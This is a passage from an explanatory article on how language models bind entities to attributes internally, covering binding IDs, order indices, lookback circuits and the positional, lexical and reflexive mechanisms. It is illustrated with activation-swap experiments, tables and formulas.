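| People | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Both | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 1.00 |

The two right-hand columns come from a control in which Feng and Steinhardt used vectors of the same length as the estimated differences but in random directions, which had no effect. This control is fairly weak, because in a space of several thousand dimensions a random direction is nearly at right angles to almost everything the model uses. The double swap is better evidence because it changes more of the network's state than either single swap, yet the original answers return. That is hard to explain if the single swaps worked by causing damage.

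The averages can't show what the difference vector consists of, because the vector includes anything that regularly distinguishes the second country in these texts from the first, such as traces of the preceding sentence. Results from other texts are more informative.

### Which vectors can serve as tags

If a model used a fixed list of tags, only the vectors on the list would work. Feng and Steinhardt tested this on the smaller LLaMA 13b. They first subtracted the tag difference from both the entity and the attribute of the second group. This gave both groups tag 0, and accuracy fell to chance. They then added new vectors to the two groups to see which would restore accuracy.

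The new vectors came from texts with three groups, which gave two differences, $\Delta(1)$ and $\Delta(2)$, for both entities and attributes. Any mixture $\eta\,\Delta(1) + \nu\,\Delta(2)$ is a point on a plane. One group's tag was fixed at a point on this plane, while the other group's tag was tested at each point on a grid.

When the two points were close together, accuracy was near 50 percent, so the model could not tell the groups apart. When they were far apart, accuracy was consistently high. Negative values of $\eta$ and $\nu$ also worked, as did points well outside the triangle formed by the model's own three tags. The valid tags therefore seem to fill a continuous region, in which the distance between two tags determines how well the model can distinguish their groups.

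### Other texts, tasks and models

Feng and Steinhardt repeated the tag swap on texts with three groups, using LLaMA and Pythia models of various sizes. They shifted the tags in a cycle, so that each entity should pick up another group's attribute. The shift was more effective in larger models, and it worked in every sufficiently large model they tested.

They also tested whether tags from one kind of text would work in another. They removed the tag differences from a text about capitals with three people, which reduced the model's accuracy to near chance (0.33), and then added differences estimated from a different task.

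| Source of the tag differences | Accuracy on the capitals task |
|---|---|
| Capitals | 0.88 |
| Parallel lists | 0.87 |
| Fruits | 0.80 |
| Shapes | 0.71 |
| Biographies | 0.47 |
| Random vectors | 0.31 |
| Nothing put back | 0.30 |

The parallel task names all the people first and then all the countries, with "respectively" at the end. The fruits task is about what people like to eat, and in the shapes task the entities are colours and the attributes are shapes. Tags from the parallel task did almost as well as the tested task's own tags, even though the people and countries appear in different places in its sentences. So the difference vectors must contain something about grouping that the tasks share, and can't consist mainly of traces of the preceding words or of exact token positions.

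Results were much worse on the biographies task, where each attribute is a description about a sentence long and the model has to infer the person's occupation from it. Feng and Steinhardt could swap the names but not the descriptions, because they replaced only the first token of each description. The mechanism is clearest when an attribute is a single word, and these experiments provide little evidence about how a model tags a longer passage.

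A further test used statements that combine three terms, such as "Carol from Italy likes arts" and "Samuel from Italy likes swimming". Feng and Steinhardt kept one term the same in both statements, gave another in the question and had the model supply the third. In all six possible arrangements, swapping one side's tags reduced accuracy from 1.00 to 0.03 or less, and swapping both sides' tags brought it back to at least 0.99. This shows that tags can link names, countries and hobbies in any direction. But if both statements mention Italy, the name alone is enough to find the hobby. The test would be harder with four statements covering two names and two countries, because the model would need both the name and the country to find the hobby.

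The model can also reason from a swapped tag. In one task for the larger LLaMA 65b, the text says that Elizabeth lives in the capital of France, and the question adds that the person living in Paris likes tan, along with similar facts about other cities. To say which colour Elizabeth likes, the model must get from her to France, from France to Paris and from Paris to tan. Its accuracy was 0.73 to 0.79. Swapping one side's tags lowered accuracy to between 0.24 and 0.28, and swapping both restored it to between 0.71 and 0.77. The low figures are about what we would expect if the model reasoned from the wrong person's country and made its usual number of mistakes.

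Models that take both images and text seem to do something similar. Saravanan, Tapaswi and Gandhi (2025) report in *Investigating Mechanisms for In-Context Vision Language Binding* that such models give an object's image tokens and the words that refer to it the same binding ID. Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025), in *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, trace these models' binding errors to failures of indices based on an object's position in the image.

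### A task without tags

Feng and Steinhardt also found a task where the model they tested, Tulu 13b, doesn't use shared tags. The prompt asks the model to classify a film review. It lists the options before the review, for example C for "Negative" and A for "Positive", so the model has to remember which letter goes with which option. They used Tulu 13b, which is fine-tuned to follow instructions, because LLaMA 30b couldn't do the task.

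They prepared a second prompt that kept the options in the same order but swapped their letters, so that A stood for "Negative" and C for "Positive". Then they copied vectors from the second prompt into the first, starting from the end of each line and working backwards. Copying the vectors for the last piece of the option word ("ative" in "Negative") and the space after it was enough to make the model use the new letters almost every time.

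The binding ID account predicts that this will have no effect. "Negative" is the first option in both prompts, so its vectors should contain the same word and the same tag in both. Since the copied vectors changed the letter, they must have contained information about the letter itself. Feng and Steinhardt call this *direct binding*. It is the first mechanism considered at the start, in which the vector at "Thailand" would include a copy of Bob's name.

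A transformer can therefore learn either method, but the experiment doesn't show when it will use each. The task might explain the difference, since it uses letters as labels instead of people and countries, and multiple-choice questions are common in instruction data. Feng and Steinhardt changed the model as well as the task, so the fine-tuning might also be responsible.

### How newer models match tags

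Feng and Steinhardt suspected that attention compares the tags, because its scores come from multiplying queries by keys, which could measure how close two tags are. They didn't test this. Researchers have since examined individual *attention heads*. Each transformer layer has many heads, which run in parallel with their own queries, keys and values.

Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, studied Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 4B on texts that put nine items in nine boxes. They compared how queries and keys vary together when a box belongs to the group in question and when it doesn't. The difference shows which directions an attention head uses to match groups. They usually found only two or three such directions. A separate set of nine or ten directions matched the identity of the item asked about. Swapping two boxes'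 values along either set moved some of the attention from one box to the other, and swapping them along both sets moved most of it. This supports Feng and Steinhardt's guess but qualifies their account, because the heads in these newer models match words as well as groups.

In *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking in large language models*, Oh and Demberg (2026) applied the tag swap to queries and keys. Their texts describe three boxes with an object in each, then give an instruction to swap the contents of two. They estimated the tags by averaging over 100 prompts with random words, then shifted them in the attention heads that determine which positions the model attends to.

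The results in Gemma 2 9B resemble those in LLaMA 30b. Shifting the query towards another tag multiplied the ratio of attention on the new group to attention on the old one by a geometric mean of about 14, and shifting the keys multiplied it by about 8. When Oh and Demberg shifted both, the effect disappeared, as expected if the head compares tags. The larger Gemma 3 12B showed the same pattern but much more weakly.

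The two Llama models Oh and Demberg tested were different. In Llama 3.1 8B, shifting the query moved attention no more than a random vector did, while shifting the keys more than tripled the ratio. Shifting both left the ratio at about 2.7 times its original value, so the two shifts didn't cancel out. These heads therefore respond to tags in the keys, but their queries don't seem to contain a matching tag that this method can find. Oh and Demberg note that their method assumes tags combine by addition, so it could miss a tag the model represents another way.

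The most substantial revision concerns texts that give a person more than one attribute. Suppose Jose was born in Austin and now lives in Berlin. If both cities had Jose's tag and nothing else, the model couldn't tell his birthplace from his home. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026), in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, found that the vector at each attribute has a two-part tag, with one part for the person and one for the relation. They tested Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 8B on generated texts of several sentences about several entities. A linear method could predict both parts of the tag almost perfectly from the vectors in a middle layer, using only two to five directions. When they plotted the vectors on the two main directions, the attributes formed a grid, with people along one axis and relations along the other.

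To test whether the model uses this grid, Dai and colleagues moved an attribute's vector across it and measured how strongly the model favoured that attribute as an answer. This measure was highest when the vector was in the cell for the right person and relation, and it declined smoothly with distance from that cell. Disturbing vectors along the grid's directions greatly reduced accuracy, while doing so along random directions had little or no effect.

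Dai and colleagues asked questions that never named the relation. They paired Sean with Perm (the city where he lives) as an example, then asked for the corresponding city for Jose. When they shifted the relation part of the tag at the example city to the next relation, the model's preference moved towards Jose's city for that relation. Feng and Steinhardt's single tag therefore looks like a special case for texts where each person has only one attribute.

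### Why addition is not enough

Addition gives the same result in any order, and this creates a difficulty for the formulas above. Suppose a model had to store the whole text about Alice and Bob in one vector by adding everything up:

$$\begin{aligned} &f_E(\text{Alice}) + b_E(0) + f_A(\text{France}) + b_A(0) \\ {}+{} &f_E(\text{Bob}) + b_E(1) + f_A(\text{Thailand}) + b_A(1) \end{aligned}$$

If Alice lived in Thailand and Bob in France, the sum would contain the same eight terms in a different order, so the total would not change. The tags would be useless because every text with two groups would add the same four tag vectors, and the total would still record only which people and countries the text mentioned.

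In the worked example, the vectors for France and Thailand were (4, 2, 2) and (2, 3, −2) before the tag swap, and (5, 1, −2) and (1, 4, 2) after it. Both pairs add up to (6, 5, 0). In the real experiment, Feng and Steinhardt added a vector at one country and subtracted the same vector at the other, so the total over all tokens didn't change either. Yet the model's answers reversed almost every time, so the information about who lives where must be in how that total is divided among the tokens.

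A transformer keeps a separate vector for each token, so the tag in the vector at "France" belongs to France. Attention preserves this separation because it scores each token's key individually before combining the values. If it gave every token the same weight, its output would be the average of the values, and the pairing would be lost. Binding France to Alice therefore takes two links. Their shared tag connects the two tokens, and each word is connected to its tag by being in the same vector. The addition formula describes the vector at a single token, but the model needs the whole sequence of vectors to represent the text.

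A tensor product doesn't need this help. If the network multiplies each country by its tag before adding, the total for the original text is

$$\text{France} \otimes b(0) + \text{Thailand} \otimes b(1)$$

and exchanging the countries gives a different total, provided that the countries differ and so do the tags. Multiplication keeps each word with its own tag even after everything has been added together. The price is size. If words and tags both have 5,000 numbers, the table has 25 million, although tags confined to a few directions would need far less space.

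*Representing Objects, Relations, and Sequences* (2015) describes a binding operation that multiplies a sum of vectors by a fixed matrix $M$. The result can have as few dimensions as the original vectors and still preserve the pairings, because $M(\text{Alice} + \text{France}) + \text{Bob} + \text{Thailand}$ generally differs from $M(\text{Alice} + \text{Thailand}) + \text{Bob} + \text{France}$. If a network instead adds unmodified word and tag vectors in one place, it can't recover the pairs later.

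The contrast with tensor products is less sharp than it seems, however. Put the two country vectors from the worked example side by side as columns of a table:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 4 \\ 2 \\ 2 \end{pmatrix} \otimes (1, 0) + \begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ 3 \\ -2 \end{pmatrix} \otimes (0, 1) = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 2 \\ 2 & 3 \\ 2 & -2 \end{pmatrix}$$

This is a tensor product in which the roles are "first country token" and "second country token". A transformer's row of token vectors always has this form, with one role per token. The architecture provides these roles without learning, and the model learns to add tags that indicate which tokens belong together.

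### Two bindings on one token

If a model relies partly on separate tokens to keep bindings distinct, it should have trouble when the text puts two bindings on the same token. Bogdan and Lindsey (2026), in *Slot Machines*, tested this with sentences like "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares and Alice consumes drinks." The model had to complete a sentence about what one of them prepares or consumes. If it only added marks for the preceding words, "food" and "drinks" would both receive marks for Alice, Bob, preparing and consuming, and nothing would distinguish the two.

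Most models did badly. Qwen3 32B was barely better than chance, and much larger models such as DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.3 70B were often wrong. A model could score 75 percent by storing one of the two bindings at each object and guessing the other, so even that score isn't success on this test. When Bogdan and Lindsey used a separate sentence for each fact, most models were almost perfect. The models also did much better on "Food is prepared by Alice and consumed by Bob", which has equally complicated grammar but lets the model store one binding at "Alice" and the other at "Bob".

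A single token can carry information about two entities. Bogdan and Lindsey trained probes on Qwen3 32B as it read descriptions of eight characters, and found that the vectors in one character's description also encode the previous character's trait. The model encodes the two traits in largely unrelated directions, so they don't get mixed up. It uses the copy of the previous character for some tasks, such as working out who came after Alice in a list. But it didn't use that copy to retrieve the binding when asked which character is tall. Replacing the copy had no effect on the answer, while replacing the vectors at the tall character's own tokens did.

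Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, two of the most capable models in the test, mostly got the difficult sentences right. Bogdan and Lindsey couldn't examine their internals but suggest several explanations. These models may combine each person and verb into a single direction, as a tensor product would, or keep the two bindings in separate sets of directions on the same token. Either would mean that they can represent within one vector bindings that LLaMA 30b's tags could represent only across several. They may instead store one binding at "food" and the other at the full stop, which would still depend on separate tokens. All the models had to answer immediately. A model that can write out its reasoning first can restate the sentence as separate facts, which gives each binding its own token.

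## Order indices and pointers

A model could also connect Bob with Thailand by counting, since Bob is the second person in the text and Thailand is the second country. It would store a number for each, called an *order index* (or an ordering ID in some papers). Two studies from 2024 found that small models use order indices, and a 2025 study of larger models worked out most of the steps.

### A circuit for finding things in boxes

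Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, studied LLaMA 7B, a smaller version of the model used in most of Feng and Steinhardt's experiments. Each text described seven objects in seven boxes ("The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q" and so on) and ended with "Box F contains the". The model named the right object 66 percent of the time, compared with 14 percent for random guessing.

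They looked for a *circuit*, a small set of attention heads that can do the task without the others. To find it, they ran the model on a second text with random boxes and objects, and replaced the signal that one head passes to another with the signal from that run. If this made the correct object less likely, the connection mattered. Working backwards from the answer, they collected 90 heads and then dropped those that contributed little. The remaining 72 form four groups, which act in this order:

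1. Five *Structure Reader* heads work at the box's label in the list (the "F" in "The apple is in Box F") and collect information from that clause.
2. Twenty *Position Detector* heads work at the label in the question. They take up the information from the list and represent the position of the correct object.
3. Seven *Position Transmitter* heads carry that position to the last token of the prompt.
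4. Forty *Value Fetcher* heads, also at the last token, use the position in their queries. They attend to "apple" and copy it.

When the output of every other head was replaced by its average, these 72 heads still scored 66 percent, while random sets of the same size scored zero. The role of the Structure Readers is the least certain. Prakash and colleagues inferred it only from the tokens these heads attend to, and disabling all five lowered the full model's accuracy only to 58 percent, so the information probably also travels by another route.

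Researchers can test what information the heads pass on by copying their output from one run of the model into another. Suppose the first text puts a document, a pot and a cross in Boxes X, Y and Z, and the question is about Box X. The second text puts a book, a cup and a computer in Boxes A, B and C, and the question is about Box C. If the output copied from the second run into the first carries the object, the model should answer "computer". If it carries the object's position, the model should answer "cross", the third object in the first text, which is not the correct answer to either question. In this test, all 40 Value Fetchers carried the object, while 14 of the 20 Position Detectors and 5 of the 7 Position Transmitters carried its position.

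The circuit also remained after further training on arithmetic. Two versions of the model trained this way scored 82 percent on the box task, and the same 72 heads recovered 88 to 89 percent of that performance.

"Position" here could mean the twelfth token or the third clause. Prakash and colleagues tried to tell these apart by changing the second text and checking how often the transplanted signal still picked out the expected object. It did so 35 percent of the time with random words before the list, and 38 percent with extra words between the object and its box. The figure fell to 25 percent with an extra clause about another object and box at the start, as we would expect if the model counts clauses, because the extra one moves every later clause down a place. The wording also mattered, since the figure was 18 percent, close to guessing, when the extra clause said that the wheel was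 *not* in Box G. The researchers speculate that the model numbers the object-box associations from the start of the text, but none of these percentages is high, and they regard the evidence as early.

### A direction for first, second and third

Dai, Heinzerling and Inui found clearer evidence later that year, in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*. They also used lists of seven boxes, mainly with Llama 2 7B, and collected the vectors at the box's label in the question. They applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. In the middle layers, one direction sorted the vectors by the box's place in the list, regardless of the box's letter. Llama 3, Qwen1.5 and Pythia models had a similar direction.

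To test whether the model uses this direction, they moved the vector for the first box along it:

$$x^* = x + \alpha B^\top(Bx + \beta v)$$

Here $x$ is the original vector, $B$ extracts its coordinates on the main directions, $\beta$ is the number of steps, and $v$ and $\alpha$ set the size of each step. In layer 8 of Llama 2 7B, $v$ was 2.5 and $\alpha$ was 3, so each step moved the vector 7.5 units. In one text, Box Z came first and contained coffee. The table shows how the model completed "Box Z contains the" after each number of steps.

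| Steps | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object that many places after coffee | stone | map | coat | string | watch | meat |
| Model's answer | stone | map | map | string | watch | meat |

"Map" repeats because each place in the list occupies a stretch of the line rather than a point, so a step of fixed length sometimes stays within a stretch or jumps over one. Across 1,000 texts for each of six relations, such as objects in boxes and goods that people sell, an object's score peaked at roughly the number of steps that matched its place in the list.

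The direction might still have encoded token position, since later boxes are also further along in the text. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui ruled this out in three ways:

- They put filler such as "I will find out that" before the list. This moves every box to a later token but leaves the second box second. The values along the direction had almost no correlation with the length of the filler and a high correlation with order.
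- They padded some texts with a repeated clause, so that the second box in one text and the third box in another were at the same token position. The direction still separated them.
- They inserted a string of "ah, ah" after the first box. If a step changed the token position, one step from the first box should now land on an "ah". The model answered with the second object, as before.

These findings all concern the vectors in the question. The study doesn't show how the model numbers the items as it first reads the list, or which heads use the numbers.

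### Token position and order index

These results seem to conflict with position independence, Feng and Steinhardt's finding that a model's answers hardly change when names and countries appear to swap positions. If the model relies on order, this apparent swap should have reversed its answers.

The experiment, however, changed only the apparent token positions and left the vectors unchanged. An order index already stored in the vector at "Thailand" would stay the same. So position independence is evidence against pairing by token position at lookup, but not against pairing by an order index inside the vector.

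The model does need token positions to work out the index, but it does this while reading the list, before the point where Feng and Steinhardt intervened.

### The lookback

*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) traces order indices from the story to the answer in Llama 3 70B. Its stories test whether a model can keep track of what characters believe. In the basic version, neither character sees what the other does, so the model only has to look up the drink that goes with a given character and container.

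They found the same pattern, which they call a *lookback*, at several stages. The model makes two copies of reference information, such as an order index. It stores one copy, the *address*, at an earlier token, next to the *payload*, which is content that a later question might require. The other copy, the *pointer*, goes to a later token. The pointer produces the attention query and the address produces the matching key, so attention brings the payload forward as the value. The term "pointer" comes from programming, where it means a stored address that a program follows to reach data.

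Suppose Bob fills a bottle with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee, and the question is what Carla believes the cup contains. On this account, the model does the following:

1. It gives each item an order index of its own kind. Bob is the first character, the bottle the first container and beer the first drink. Carla, the cup and coffee are the second of each.
2. At "coffee" it stores copies of Carla's index and the cup's index. Together they form the address "second character, second container". The payload is coffee's own index, "second drink".
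3. The question mentions Carla and the cup, and the model copies their indices to the last token. This is the pointer.
4. The pointer matches the address at "coffee", and attention brings back "second drink". This is the *binding lookback*. The last token now represents which drink is the answer, but not yet the word for it.
5. "Second drink" then serves as a new pointer. It matches the index stored at "coffee", and this time the payload is the word itself. This is the *answer lookback*, and the model outputs "coffee".

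A model might learn the seemingly roundabout method of fetching a number and then using it to fetch a word from the same place partly because the story comes before the question. The model can't prepare every possible answer in advance, but it can store information with addresses that make it easy to find.

### Testing each step

Each experiment used 80 pairs of stories, chosen from those the model answered correctly. The most informative experiment separates the effect of the order number from that of the word. In the second story, Carla comes first and fills her cup with tea, and Bob comes second with another new drink, while the question stays the same. The experimenter takes the vector at the last token of the run on this second story and puts it into the run on the original story, one layer at a time.

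After layer 56, the model answered "tea" in all 80 cases, so by then the vector contained the word. Between layers 34 and 52, it answered "beer", which does not appear in the second story and is the wrong answer in the original one. The lookback account predicts this result. In the second story the answer is the first drink, so the transplanted vector contains "first drink", which leads to "beer" in the original story. A vector that carried the word "tea" or Carla's name probably would not produce this answer.

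Another experiment tested what the model stores at the drink words. The two stories used the same words but had their sentences in opposite orders. Prakash and colleagues replaced the vector at "beer" with the vector at "beer" from the other story, and did the same for "coffee". Since the words stayed the same, only the indices could make a difference. Between layers 33 and 38, the swap changed the answer from "coffee" to "beer", because the vector at "beer" now had the address that the question about Carla and her cup pointed to.

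They also swapped the vectors at the characters and containers, where the indices originate. When they held the drinks' vectors fixed, swaps between layers 20 and 34 changed the answer to the other drink. The answer generally stayed the same when they let the drinks' vectors update, because the address and the pointer are both copies of these indices and still match after the swap. Feng and Steinhardt's double tag swap preserved the original answers in the same way.

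A longer version of the story adds that Bob can see what Carla does, so Bob should now know what is in the cup. The model seems to handle this with a third lookback. To test this, Prakash and colleagues transplanted vectors from a story where the character could see into one that said he couldn't. Transplanting the vectors of the sentence about seeing changed the answer at layers 10 to 23, and transplanting those of the question and answer tokens changed it after layer 31. Between those ranges, the answer changed only when both sets were transplanted together. This makes sense if the address stays at the sentence and the pointer moves to the question, since changing only one creates a mismatch. It is less clear what the payload contains, but they speculate that it is the order index of the character being watched.

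The swaps gave the same pattern in Llama 3.1 405B and Qwen2.5 14B, and Qwen also showed it in stories with three characters, three containers and three drinks. These lists are very short, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that order indices become unreliable in the middle of longer ones.

The evidence from BigToM, an existing collection of more varied stories, is preliminary. In Llama 3 70B, pointers and payloads appeared in layers similar to those for the stories about drinks, but in different directions. The model may therefore represent "first" with different vectors in different kinds of stories. Feng and Steinhardt's tags carried over between tasks, but those tasks were much more alike than these two collections of stories.

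### One mechanism or two

Most of the experiments can't be used to determine whether binding IDs and order indices are the same thing under two names. When each person has exactly one country, binding ID and order always agree, and swapping one swaps the other. Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference between two binding IDs by comparing first countries with second countries, so their estimate could equally be the difference between two order indices. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) uses the same approach at the question, where it averages separately over questions about the first pair and questions about the second, and calls the results binding IDs.

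An order index has to lie on a scale, whereas a binding ID only has to match between an entity and its attribute. Any set of distinguishable tags would work as binding IDs, and the tag for the second group wouldn't have to lie between the tags for the first and third. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui's steps are good evidence for a scale, because moving along one direction takes the model through the objects roughly in sequence.

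But matching doesn't seem to require a tag to have a valid place on the scale, since Feng and Steinhardt's invented tags worked even when they were far from any the model had produced. The two findings fit together if the model uses order indices as its tags but compares them only by similarity, so other vectors can also serve as tags.

An order index also doesn't bind two items unless the model uses it to match one with the other. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui wrote texts that mention objects and boxes in order without putting anything in a box, for instance by saying that the bell and Box F "are scattered around". The values of the objects and boxes along the order direction were correlated almost as strongly as before, so the model apparently numbers items whether or not the text connects them.

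The lookback account makes this more precise by giving "coffee" two kinds of index. One kind is copied from Carla and the cup, and indicates whose drink it is and where it is. The other is coffee's own place among the drinks. The copied indices serve as a binding ID, and the binding lookback returns coffee's own index. In the stories that Prakash and colleagues used, coffee's indices are all "second", so the experiments support the account as a whole better than they support these separate roles.

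A text that introduces people in one order and gives their countries in another would test whether a model simply matches the first person with the first country. In "Alice and Bob are neighbours. Bob lives in France and Alice lives in Thailand," Alice is the first person, but she is in the second pair and lives in the second country. A model that matched by order would place her in France. If the model correctly places her in Thailand, the vector at "Thailand" might contain a copy of Alice's index ("first person") or the number of the pair ("second pair").

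We can find out which by replacing that vector with the one at "Egypt" from a text in the ordinary order: "Carol and Dave are neighbours. Carol lives in Italy and Dave lives in Egypt." Egypt is also in the second pair, but its owner is the second person. If the model matches pair numbers, Egypt will take Thailand's place and Alice's city will become Cairo. If it matches an index copied from the owner, Egypt will belong to Bob, who will then have two countries while Alice has none.

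Another way to separate a box's number from the numbers of its objects is to use unequal lists, as Dai, Heinzerling and Inui did. In one set, three boxes shared seven objects, so the second box held the fourth and fifth objects. A box was still closer along the order direction to its own contents than to other objects, which suggests that the values follow the groups rather than separate counts of boxes and objects. This evidence is weak because a box and its contents come at about the same point in the list anyway, and the study measured only distances for these texts. A better test would be to steer the second box's vector and check whether the answer moves by one object or by one whole group.

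## What happens when entities multiply

The experiments behind the lookback account used two or three entity groups, few enough for order indices to explain nearly everything the models did. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested lists of 3 to 20 groups and found that order indices explain much less as the list grows. They studied nine Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. All nine did two tasks, one about objects in boxes and one about musicians at a festival. Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 7B did eight more, on subjects ranging from chemistry experiments to Python dictionaries.

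### One swap, three predictions

Take the text "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, and Tim loves tea", followed by the question "What does Tim love?" Gur-Arieh and colleagues distinguish three ways for a model to find the answer:

- The *positional mechanism* uses an order index. Tim is in the fourth group, so the model retrieves the food or drink from the fourth group.
- The *lexical mechanism* uses the identity of the item in the question. The model looks for whatever is bound to "Tim".
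- The *reflexive mechanism* uses a pointer to the answer itself. An earlier step has already found a pointer to "tea", and the model follows it back to that word in the text.

All three give "tea". To tell them apart, the researchers wrote a second text with a different question: "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, and Tim loves tea. What does Ann love?" They took the vector at the last token of this run and put it into the run on the first text. They chose a layer where this vector represents what the model should look up, but not yet the answer. Each mechanism now predicts a different word:

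| Mechanism | What the transplanted vector carries | Answer in the first text |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | "second group" | jam |
| Lexical | "Ann" | ale |
| Reflexive | a pointer to "pie" | pie |

If the swap has no effect, the model still answers "tea".

### Why a model needs pointers

The lexical mechanism can't answer some questions, such as "Who loves tea?" A query built from "tea" could find Tim only if the vector at "Tim" contained a copy of "tea". But "tea" comes later in the text, and attention never moves information to an earlier token.

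The model can still find Tim through "tea", because the vector at "tea" can contain information about the words before it. According to Gur-Arieh and colleagues, it contains a pointer that came from "Tim" and leads back to it. The model copies this pointer from "tea" in the list to "tea" in the question, and then to the last token, where it uses the pointer to find "Tim" and retrieve the name.

This explains why the model has to go through "tea", but not why "tea" would store a pointer to Tim instead of his name. The swap described above can't distinguish these possibilities, since the model would answer "pie" whether the transplanted vector contained a pointer to "pie" or the word itself. The researchers therefore changed the second text so that its answer was a word absent from the first, such as "cod". If the vector contained the word itself, the model should answer "cod", whereas a pointer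 would have no matching word in the first text.

The model did not answer "cod". A separate mechanism might have blocked answers missing from the text, so the researchers repeated the swap one layer later, after the model had retrieved its answer. This time the model answered "cod", which rules out such a mechanism.

Experiments that block attention support the same account. When the answer came first in its group, accuracy fell to 6 percent after the researchers stopped the word in the question from attending to its earlier mention and the token after it. When the answer came second, accuracy stayed at 90 percent even when the word in the question could not attend to any of the listed items. The model can start a lexical search from the question alone, but it has to fetch a pointer from the list.

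### The middle of a long list

With 20 groups, the positional mechanism determined the answer almost by itself when the transplanted index was for the first or last group. In the middle of the list, it accounted for only about 20 percent of answers.

That figure counts only answers from exactly the group the index specified. Many of the other answers matched none of the three predictions, and these became rarer with distance from the specified group. An index for the tenth group might lead the model to answer from the ninth or eleventh. So the order index still affects the answer in the middle of a list, but it points to a range of nearby groups instead of a single one.

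The other two mechanisms compensate for this, and how much each contributes depends on where the answer comes in its clause. In groups of three items, the model relied mostly on the reflexive mechanism when the answer was the first item, mostly on the lexical mechanism when it was the last, and on both when it was the middle one. We would expect this if pointers exist to handle answers that come before the words in the question.

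All nine models showed this pattern, although the positional mechanism was stronger in the larger Qwen models. The pattern also held when the researchers mixed twelve phrasings in the same text, such as "is stored in box A" and "ended up in box A".

Longer lists also contain more words, so the researchers padded the shorter lists with irrelevant sentences until they were as long as the lists of 20. The results stayed close to those for the unpadded lists, so the number of groups matters more than the number of words. A probe trained to predict a group's place in the list from the model's vectors also did well at both ends but confused the middle groups, more often as the list grew.

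### A formula for the mixture

Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined the three mechanisms in a formula that gives a score $Y_i$ to the candidate answer in each group $i$:

$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal{N}\!\left(i \mid i_P, \sigma(i_P)^2\right) + w_{\text{lex}}[i_L]\,\mathbf{1}\{i = i_L\} + w_{\text{ref}}[i_R]\,\mathbf{1}\{i = i_R\}$$

Here $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$ are the groups that the positional, lexical and reflexive signals point to. $\mathcal{N}$ is a bell curve centred on $i_P$, and $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 if the condition in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The positional signal therefore raises the scores of several neighbouring groups, while each of the other signals raises the score of just one. The width of the bell curve depends on where $i_P$ falls in a list of $n$ groups:

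$$\sigma(i_P) = \alpha\left(\frac{i_P}{n}\right)^2 + \beta\,\frac{i_P}{n} + \gamma$$

The researchers estimated the weights and the constants $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ from the model's behaviour.

In the swap with Ann and Tim, $i_P = 2$, $i_L = 1$ and $i_R = 3$. Suppose that $w_{\text{pos}} = 10$, $w_{\text{lex}} = 3$, $w_{\text{ref}} = 1$ and $\sigma = 1$. These values are invented for illustration. The height of the bell curve is 0.399 at the centre, 0.242 one group away and 0.054 two groups away, so the scores are

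$$\begin{aligned} Y_{\text{ale}} &= 2.42 + 3 = 5.42 & Y_{\text{jam}} &= 3.99 \\ Y_{\text{pie}} &= 2.42 + 1 = 3.42 & Y_{\text{tea}} &= 0.54 \end{aligned}$$

To turn scores into probabilities, we raise $e$ to the power of each score and divide by the total. This gives about 72 percent for ale, 17 for jam, 10 for pie and less than 1 for tea, so the lexical signal determines the most likely answer. With the same weights but a narrower bell curve ($\sigma = 0.4$), jam would score 9.97 and get more than 99 percent, so changing the width of the curve alone can change which mechanism determines the most likely answer.

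To fit the formula, the researchers made 150 swaps for every combination of the three indices in a list of 20, which gave 8,000 average probability distributions. They estimated the weights from 70 percent of these and used the rest for validation and testing. The table shows how well the formula and several cut-down versions matched Gemma 2 2B on the music task, where each group has a person, a type of music and an instrument. The measure is one minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence. It is 1 for identical distributions and 0 for distributions that don't overlap.

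| Version of the formula | Asked for first item | Second item | Third item |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three signals | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| All three, but position picks a single group | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| No positional signal | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| No lexical signal | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| No reflexive signal | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Position alone, as a bell curve | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Position alone, picking a single group | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
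| Equal probability for every group | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

The full formula's predictions score 0.95 on average. Predictions that assume models go by an exact order index average 0.44, below the 0.50 for a uniform guess. They score low because they put all the probability on one group, so they don't overlap with the model's distribution when it answers with a different group. A uniform guess always overlaps a little. In Qwen2.5 7B the exact index and the uniform guess scored about the same, and the exact index didn't do clearly better than guessing in either model.

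Much of the improvement comes from modeling the positional signal as a bell curve spread over nearby positions. A model with only this signal scored between 0.69 and 0.84. Removing the lexical signal had little effect when the answer was the first item, as did removing the reflexive signal when the answer was the last, which is consistent with the swaps.

The formula adds up the signals but has no term for interactions between them. For example, a lexical signal close to the positional one becomes stronger and weakens the positional signal, whereas a reflexive signal close to the lexical one suppresses the lexical signal. The formula's fit suggests that these interactions don't change the totals much.

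To test text that was less like a bare list, the researchers also put filler sentences between the groups in the box task for Gemma 2 2B, up to 500 tokens at a time and 10,000 in total. The mixture stayed much the same as the text grew to about ten times its original length. With more filler, the lexical signal weakened, so the model relied slightly more on the positional signal, which was also becoming more blurred. At 10,000 tokens, the positional signal had almost disappeared for the first half of the list, apart from the first group. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that this could be why language models often miss information in the middle of long texts, an effect called "lost in the middle".

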